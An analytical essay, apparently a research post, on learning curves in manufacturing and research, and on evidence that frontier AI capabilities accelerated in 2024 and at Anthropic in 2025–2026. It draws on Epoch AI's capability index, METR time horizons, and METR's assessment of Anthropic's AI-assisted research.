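The contract prices are the weakest evidence. The effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original figure. Lafond and colleagues also left out the Quartermaster branch, whose prices rose, because it differed clearly from the others. That branch bought common goods such as clothing, which manufacturers already made in large quantities before the war. Wright's law would predict little learning there, but excluding a branch because of its result still makes the remaining evidence look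 more consistent.

However, some of the progress credited to time may also have come from the surge in demand. In the labour data, the time trend alone reduced labour per unit by more than 20% a year, much too fast for ordinary peacetime progress. New machinery and military research probably contributed, and the war greatly increased both. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for individual products, so they could not separate these effects. The study is good evidence that a surge in demand can make costs fall faster, but it can't show how much of the effect came from workers and managers learning on the job.

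The results may also not apply to technologies whose designs change often. Wartime factories mostly produced large numbers of the same design, and the effect of experience varied greatly between products.

### More researchers for the same growth rate

Research can also lower costs without any increase in production. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth as the product of two factors:

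growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law. They divided total research spending by chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but sustaining that growth rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

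In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research across the industry as a whole had increased 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending is counted. Even the lowest estimate would mean that the steady trend depended on a large and continuing increase in research. They found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine, and research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied.

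A steady growth rate can therefore hide large changes in its causes. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of research went with about five doublings of transistors. If research gets harder as chips improve, and not simply as time passes, the growth rate of transistor counts depends on how fast research effort grows. Under that assumption, if the number of researchers had stopped growing in 2014, the doubling time would have lengthened gradually from two years to four over about 15 years.

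On the same assumption, a one-time doubling in the number of researchers would double the growth rate at first, but the extra growth would slowly fade. Ten years later, chips would still be improving about a third faster than before the doubling. With only a decade of data, this temporary increase in the growth rate would be easy to mistake for a permanent one.

These calculations extend the findings of Bloom and colleagues, who assume that Moore's law grew at a constant rate over the whole period. Their data therefore can't show whether a surge in research caused the shift from a three-year to a two-year chip cycle in the 1990s. But the same reasoning applies to other inputs that must keep growing to sustain a trend, such as spending on training compute or, if AI takes over part of AI research, the work of AI systems.

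### New designs with more room to improve

The discussion so far has assumed that the exponent w stays fixed while production or research effort changes. A new design can change w itself. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright studied how manufacturers got better at making a fixed design. His results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when engineers replace that design. *Metaprogress functions* treats the development of new techniques as a separate learning process.

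One explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers try out variations and keep the best one so far. If the variations are random, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best yet, and the ten-thousandth has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Manufacturers would therefore find about as many improvements in their first 100 attempts as in the next 9,900. If each improvement cuts cost by a similar percentage, cost follows Wright's law. A new design gives them a new set of variations to try, some of which may be much better than anything possible with the old design.

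The new design's cost may also fall more with each doubling of cumulative production. If it falls by 30% instead of 20%, w rises from 0.322 to 0.515. If cumulative production still doubles every three years, cost then falls by 11.2% a year instead of 7.2%. Unlike faster output growth, a higher w bends the cost trend immediately. It also bends the line on a chart of cost against cumulative production, so that chart can help distinguish the two causes, as long as falling costs aren't driving output.

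The complexity of a design may help determine w. According to a theory by McNerney and colleagues, which Lafond and colleagues summarize, complex designs improve more slowly because engineers have to change several parts together. Suppose a change to one part has a 1 in 4 chance of improving it. If that change also requires changes to two other parts with the same chance of improving, and all three have to improve, the chance of success is 1 in 64. A design whose parts can change independently would therefore improve faster with the same number of attempts.

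A new design can also cause a temporary burst without any change in w, because its cumulative production starts again from a low level. Suppose manufacturers have made a million units of an old design and add 100,000 a year. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the old design's cost falls by 3% in the next year. If they have made only 10,000 units of a new design and add 10,000 a year, its cumulative production doubles in the next year, so its cost falls by 20%. If output stays the same, the new design's cost will have more than halved after nine years, but it will then be falling by only 3% a year.

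The size of this burst depends on how much experience carries over from the old design. Irwin and Klenow, whose work Lafond and colleagues also review, found that experience carried over between generations in only two of the seven models of DRAM memory they studied. If that is typical, manufacturers often have to start learning again with a new generation. A technology's overall trend may then consist of many short bursts, and its growth rate will depend partly on how often new designs arrive.

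The measured w can also fall without any new design if some parts of the cost fall more slowly than others, as the cost of library preparation may have in DNA sequencing. Suppose half of a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and the other half doesn't fall at all. The total falls by 10% with the first doubling but only about 5% with the sixth. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which examines equipment for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen, criticizes the usual practice of crediting all cost reductions to cumulative production.

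## Did AI capabilities start improving faster in 2024?

The largest language models seem to have started improving faster in 2024, although the compute used to train them has grown at about the same rate since 2020. Epoch AI's index of benchmark results rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and it suggests a small jump as well as a faster growth rate. The size of the change is uncertain, partly because AI capability has no natural unit.

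### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark shows progress for only a few years. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 1% on mock papers for the AIME, a difficult American maths competition. GSM8K was almost too easy to show further progress, and the mock AIME was too hard to show any earlier progress. The ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale with Ho and colleagues' method, which uses this equation:

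expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimated all of these together from 1,123 results covering 147 models and 39 benchmarks. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two.

Suppose α is 0.25. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model ten ECI points higher scores 92%, and one twenty points higher scores 99%. The second ten points add much less to the score, but each ten points multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 12. The ECI is therefore already similar to a logarithmic scale, so points per year can serve as a growth rate.

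Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 on its capabilities scale. Between those two models, scores rose from 7% to about 90% on the mock AIME and from 1% to about 26% on FrontierMath, whose problems can take experts hours or days. The 20-point gain would take two and a half years at 8 points a year, or 16 months at 15 points a year.

### How METR measures time horizons

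METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It has models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability.

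METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are rough, because it averages the successful attempts and relies on estimates where nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One likely cause of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

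The latest horizons are the least certain because the best models now succeed at most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which only partly solved the problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Analysis choices also affect the latest horizons more. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction that had shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so it hardly changes a trend over several years, but it could matter for a trend over a few months.

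### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and kept only the 17 models that set a new record between then and December 2025. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint. The lines fit best with the breakpoint at 8 April 2024. Scores grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

The two-part line had a lower BIC than a single straight line. Epoch puts the Bayes factor at 5.7, so someone who thought a bend and a straight line equally likely should now give the bend a probability of about 85%. When Epoch resampled the data, the two-part line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. This is reasonably good but not overwhelming evidence of a bend, and the false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations are a reason for extra caution.

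The size and date of the change are less certain. Epoch's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. The earlier slope is hard to measure because few benchmark results exist for older models. In this version of the index, the interval for GPT-4's score is 115 to 133, a range equal to about two years of progress at the old rate.

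The same method applied to METR's time horizons gives a smaller, later change, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses METR's newer set of tasks, reports a larger change, from roughly threefold annual growth before 2024 to tenfold since. Annual doublings rose from 1.6 to 3.3, a slope ratio of about 2.1. So even for one measure, the estimated acceleration depends on the version of the data and the date at which the analyst splits it.

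### What changed when models began to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as with a numerical solution or a program that has to pass tests. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

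In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers now trained all major general-purpose models this way, and that the resulting gains had come largely without larger training runs. This fits the steady growth of training compute and suggests that the 2024 change came more from a new design with room to improve than from a surge in inputs.

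"Reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that developers made within a few months of one another, including training with much more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute on each answer. The capability data can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Eight curves and four measures

The analysis behind the April 2024 result compared a single straight line only with two lines joined at a bend, so it could not distinguish a sudden change of pace from a gradual speedup. It also could not detect a jump, because the two lines had to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed both problems by comparing eight curves.

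| Curve | Equation | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Jump, rate change or both |
| Straight line with at most one breakpoint | BIC decides whether to include the breakpoint | Constant rate or one rate change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rate rises more and more slowly |
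| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rate rises without limit by a finite date |

Epoch fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems. For each measure, it used expanding-window cross-validation: it fitted every curve to the data up to a cutoff date, compared the curve's predictions with later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Because this method scores only predictions, a flexible curve does not score better for fitting noise in past data. Epoch had decided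 in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, because frequent small releases can look like faster progress. Some versions used only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, while others tracked the record day by day. Epoch also tested the result by removing observations and checking whether a different curve then performed best. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

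Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best overall fit for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their trend was about two to three times as steep. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, but the three positive results are not independent, since they cover many of the same models and the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. Epoch also chose in 2026 to separate reasoning models from the rest, when it was already known that reasoning had mattered. Cross-validation tests how well a curve predicts, but it doesn't correct for using hindsight to choose which curves to test.

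### How large was the jump?

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. To compare the jump with the rate change, the table shows both of Epoch's trend lines and extends the non-reasoning one to June 2026 at the same slope.

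| Date | Non-reasoning trend | Reasoning trend | Gap | Part due to the jump | Part due to the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.0 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 13.5 |

The jump equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. After about seven months, the faster rate had added as much progress as the jump, and by June 2026 it accounted for three-quarters of the gap between actual capabilities and the old trend.

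These figures are rough because the lines are fitted to only 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones. Individual models also vary widely around the lines. For a new record-setting model in September 2024, Epoch's 90% range was 133 to 141 on the reasoning line and about 127 to 138 on the non-reasoning line. The non-reasoning line is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without reasoning models, since developers would presumably have put more effort into other methods.

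### Did progress speed up before the first reasoning model?

The timing of the acceleration in the ECI doesn't fit well with reasoning models as the cause. Epoch estimates that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and Epoch's interval for that date ends in August, a month before the release. Epoch's estimate for METR's series is October 2024, after the release, but other fits to METR's data put the acceleration in the first months of 2024.

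The April date could be a side effect of forcing the two fitted lines to meet. If there was a jump, the second line has to start climbing before it to be high enough afterward. Between 8 April and the release of o1-preview on 12 September, the steeper ECI line gained about 3 points on the old trend. This is most of the 4.7-point jump in the table, so a one-time jump in September could have produced a fitted bend in April.

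However, non-reasoning models also seem to have started improving faster. In Epoch's latest data, the highest score among these models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points between that version and GPT-4.5, less than 11 months later. METR's first set of time horizons shows a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, had a horizon of 19 minutes, more than twice that of any model from before 2024. Its October update had a horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for the reasoning model o1-preview.

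The slow year after GPT-4 may partly reflect an error in GPT-4's score. Epoch's latest interval for that score runs from 121 to 130, and if the true score were 121, the record would have risen by over 6 points in those 13 months instead of 1.4. But the later non-reasoning models are hard to explain if the whole change came with o1-preview. Developers may have started to use more reinforcement learning, or better training data, before they released models that reason at length. It seems safest to date the change to 2024 and to treat reasoning models as a major cause but perhaps not the only one.

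### Sudden or gradual?

For each measure, Epoch found that several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best fit. The choice has little effect on the fit to past data but greatly changes forecasts, because the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date while the reasoning split continues at 14 points a year.

Later data fit a straight line well. All 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, are within about 2 points of Epoch's line. But this is a weaker test than it sounds. If the rate had risen steadily from 11.3 to 17 points a year over those 21 months, scores would never have been more than 1.2 points below a straight line joining the two ends. The scatter of individual models would easily hide a curve that slight. The data do make an extreme acceleration unlikely, but they can't distinguish a constant new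 rate from one that rose by half. (Anthropic's internal index shows a separate acceleration of 1.9 times from October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).)

### Beyond mathematics and programming

Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that show it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted and where reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML V2, which does not show the acceleration, also involves programming, but it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It is a weak counterexample, though, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

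METR has since tried to measure performance on less clear-cut tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

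Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models can handle only much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

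These results are good reasons not to treat a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over, but they are little evidence about whether progress sped up in 2024. A model can be poor at judgement and still be improving at it faster than before. Testing for that would require scores on the same tasks from before and after 2024. Naam's comparison is about the growth rate, but it covers only a few months of 2026. Nobody has shown whether progress on work that is hard to check sped up in 2024.

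### Would another scale remove the bend?

Unlike a kilogram, a point on the ECI does not represent a fixed amount. If every point above 130 were redefined as half a point, the models' ranking would stay the same, but growth of 15 points a year would become 7.5, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

Epoch's equation rules this out by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and steepness. Another curve could fit the results about as well but give different gaps between models. The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured reasoning models in the index at about the time they appeared. As models improved, researchers wrote harder tests, many of them in mathematics and programming, where reasoning models are strongest.

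Time horizons have a natural unit, but it isn't clear that equal increases in time are equal increases in capability. By Cotra's figures, the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, less than three months later. That gain is larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it is only slightly more than one doubling. METR's trend could also bend because its task suite combines separate sets of short and long tasks, and the relationship between task length and success may differ between them.

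This objection casts more doubt on the size of the change than on its existence. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't create a sharp bend unless the scale itself changes at about the level that models had reached in 2024. New benchmarks could have caused such a change in the ECI, and the mix of tasks could have caused one in the time horizon, but both would have had to happen at about the same time. More likely, models did start improving faster at the kinds of tasks these measures cover. A slope ratio of about two is a reasonable summary for the ECI, but it doesn't mean that AI capabilities in general are improving twice as fast.

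### Will the faster rate last?

The 2024 change could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' compute. Suppose reinforcement learning began at 1% of a developer's training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fivefold. Its share would double every year and reach 64% after six years. If reinforcement learning compute grew fiftyfold a year instead, its share would reach 100% after two years. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total. Progress that depended on the rapid growth of reinforcement learning would then slow, even if the method still worked.

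The ECI showed no sign of this slowdown up to June 2026. The last three models to set a record, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored slightly above Epoch's straight line.

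## Did Anthropic's progress jump or speed up in 2025 and 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's earlier trend. Later models, several of them unreleased, make a lasting speedup more likely, though at first the result looked like a one-time jump from a larger model. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure is uncertain, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

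### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. A straight line through the models before Mythos Preview rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about 1 point above the line.

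If Anthropic's methods had suddenly become much better, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the improvement came too late for it. Mythos Preview's size is a simpler explanation. The model reportedly belonged to a new class larger than the Opus line, so it could score higher even if Anthropic's methods were improving no faster than before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, speculated that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, so Mythos Preview may have been a large step for Anthropic without being unusual for the industry.

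One model also provides very little evidence about a growth rate. Anthropic tried two breakpoints in its system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.9. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The ratios differ so much because the later break leaves less time for the same gain. A gain of 5.8 points adds 16 points a year if it is spread over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, but 35 if it is spread over the two months since Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

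Opus 4.7 is weak evidence against a rate change, though, because a smaller model normally scores below the largest one of the same date, and a chart of record holders would leave it out. Judging whether the leading models were improving faster required seeing what came after Mythos Preview.

### What METR saw

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

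Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. METR's list, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, records of how much more efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

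Anthropic could also remove anything non-public from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than they should.

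The AECI result is most of what remains public. METR estimates the slope ratio since October 2025 at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It says Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a ratio closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. METR had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely. Research gets harder as it advances, and progress had depended heavily on growing compute, so a large acceleration would have required some other input to grow remarkably fast.

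### Why the unreleased models matter

The unreleased models are the main reason to prefer a rate change to a jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, known only as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models.

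METR could date an unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. But if models typically reach employees three months before the public, using release dates for older models and internal dates for new ones would make the series appear to gain three months of progress at once, which is more than half the size of the Mythos jump.

Including unreleased models could also bias the comparison, because records tend to rise as more models are counted. METR does list one unreleased model from 2022, but if the other older models are mostly released ones, the recent data cover a larger share of the models that existed. This effect is probably small compared with a doubling, but it could matter if the true ratio is closer to 1.3.

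### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the total uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 2024 case had the same problem of scale.

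The old rate is uncertain too. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio fell to 1.4 with models from all developers included. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration came from how people measured the older models. If Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks, its own series might still be the better guide to its progress.

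METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it had Anthropic's internal figures for many kinds of training. Steady growth in compute still helps to sustain the old trend, but compute would have to grow faster to speed that trend up. Suppose compute growth had supplied half of the old rate of progress and nothing else changed. Compute would then have had to grow three times as fast to double the total rate. For a company whose compute had been growing fivefold a year, like the industry's, that means 125-fold growth a year, which anyone with the company's records would notice.

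### Jump, rate change or curve?

The simplest way to compare the possible explanations is by how far above the old line each would put the leading model at different dates. The table assumes that the old rate was 13.6 points a year and that METR's ratio of 1.9 applies to it. The curve starts at the old rate in October 2025 and speeds up steadily, so that a year later it reaches the same level that METR's ratio gives.

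| Explanation | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in April 2026, old rate afterwards | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Jump in April 2026, then 1.6 times the old rate | 5.8 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 1.9 times the old rate from October 2025 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 18.4 | 24.5 |
| Smooth acceleration from October 2025 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 27.5 | 49.0 |

If progress had sped up lastingly in October 2025, the leading model would have been 6.1 points above the old trend line by April 2026. Mythos Preview, which looked like an outlier that month, was 5.8 points above it, so the faster trend can explain its position without a separate jump. Opus 4.7 then looks like a smaller model that lagged behind the leader.

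The second row also allows for a jump, using an informal refit of the scores in which a jump at Mythos Preview leaves a slope ratio of about 1.6. By October 2026, its projection differs from the one based on METR's ratio by only 2.3 points. That is about the usual scatter of record-setting models around Epoch AI's trend, so a handful of unreleased models probably can't show which projection is right. A jump followed by a smaller rate change therefore remains quite plausible, though a jump alone looks much less likely.

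The smooth curve has the same average growth over the year as METR's ratio, but it implies a faster rate now, which would be 2.8 times the old one by October 2026. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there is evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further. Most of that evidence seems not to be public.

Another year of leading models would distinguish all four explanations, though a comparison within one size class might do it sooner. If larger models caused a jump, successive Opus models should have stayed near the old trend line, whereas better methods should have raised them further and further above it. This comparison would require Opus models with similar training budgets and results on the same tests.

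### Was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI?

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the reason. On this view Anthropic went through in late 2025 the single acceleration that OpenAI had gone through in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The cause would be reasoning training, and once Anthropic had made the change there would be no reason to expect another.

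Public data offer some support for the catching-up explanation. Across all developers, record-setting models stayed close to Epoch AI's straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, with no second bend. METR's lower ratio for all developers also fits, because the earlier trend would already include OpenAI's faster progress. But if catching up were the whole explanation, the industry's leading edge should have kept growing at its old pace, with a ratio near 1. If METR's ratio of 1.4 is accurate, catching up explains only part of the change.

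The timing also fits the argument poorly, because Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The argument could still be right, since a developer can introduce a method well before using it in large-scale training. Anthropic's records of reinforcement learning compute would show when that larger-scale training began. METR saw such records, which may be why it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025.

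The size of the acceleration may be a better test. Before October 2025, Anthropic was gaining 13.6 AECI points a year, and its new rate is about 26. Epoch's trend for reasoning models rises by 14 ECI points a year. The two units differ because Anthropic's index includes different benchmarks. If they were the same, Anthropic would already have been improving at the pace of OpenAI's reasoning models before October 2025, and its new rate would be far above that pace. Comparing the rates properly would require scoring both companies' models on one set of tests, including models from before each company's acceleration.

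The industry's overall growth can also speed up without any company changing pace. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold all along. The total sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, if Anthropic takes the lead in capabilities, the industry's record can start to rise at Anthropic's rate.

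### How much was AI's doing?

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but it calls this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. Anthropic had said that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance. Both can be true if AI's share grew over the following months, as METR thinks it did.

According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some experiments used to go undone because each would have taken a day or two of programming, and that with AI, staff now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress. Staff described AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

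Measures of individual productivity give much larger numbers than the AECI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought.

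An individual gain has to pass through other limits before it speeds up the company. A faster programmer may still wait for computers to become free. Anthropic dealt with this in April through an elasticity, which says how strongly progress responds to researchers' output:

rate of progress ÷ rate without AI = (productivity gain)^ε

In a poll, 130 employees reported an average gain of about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, which implies an ε of about 0.19. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75 times, which implies about 0.40.

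| Estimate | Progress with a gain of 4 | Progress with a gain of 12 | Gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 40 |
| Greenblatt | 1.75 times | 2.7 times | 5.6 |

If staff really were 12 times as productive, progress could fall well short of doubling or go well beyond it. But the polls probably overstate the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says AI is very unlikely to be even as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The benchmark trend is better evidence of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The polls mainly show that many employees find the models very useful.

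### The doubling threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because one threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing the risks of its models, is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. A jump like the one at Mythos Preview would not meet this threshold, however large, because the faster pace has to last. A doubling that came from hiring or from the first use of reasoning training would not meet it either.

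METR (2026) had already found, in a May review, that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. The staff survey was small and its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but was less confident, because its models now did so well on its best tests of research tasks that the tests were no longer very informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, but Anthropic did not think AI had doubled the speed of its research.

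The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

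In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing after she read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

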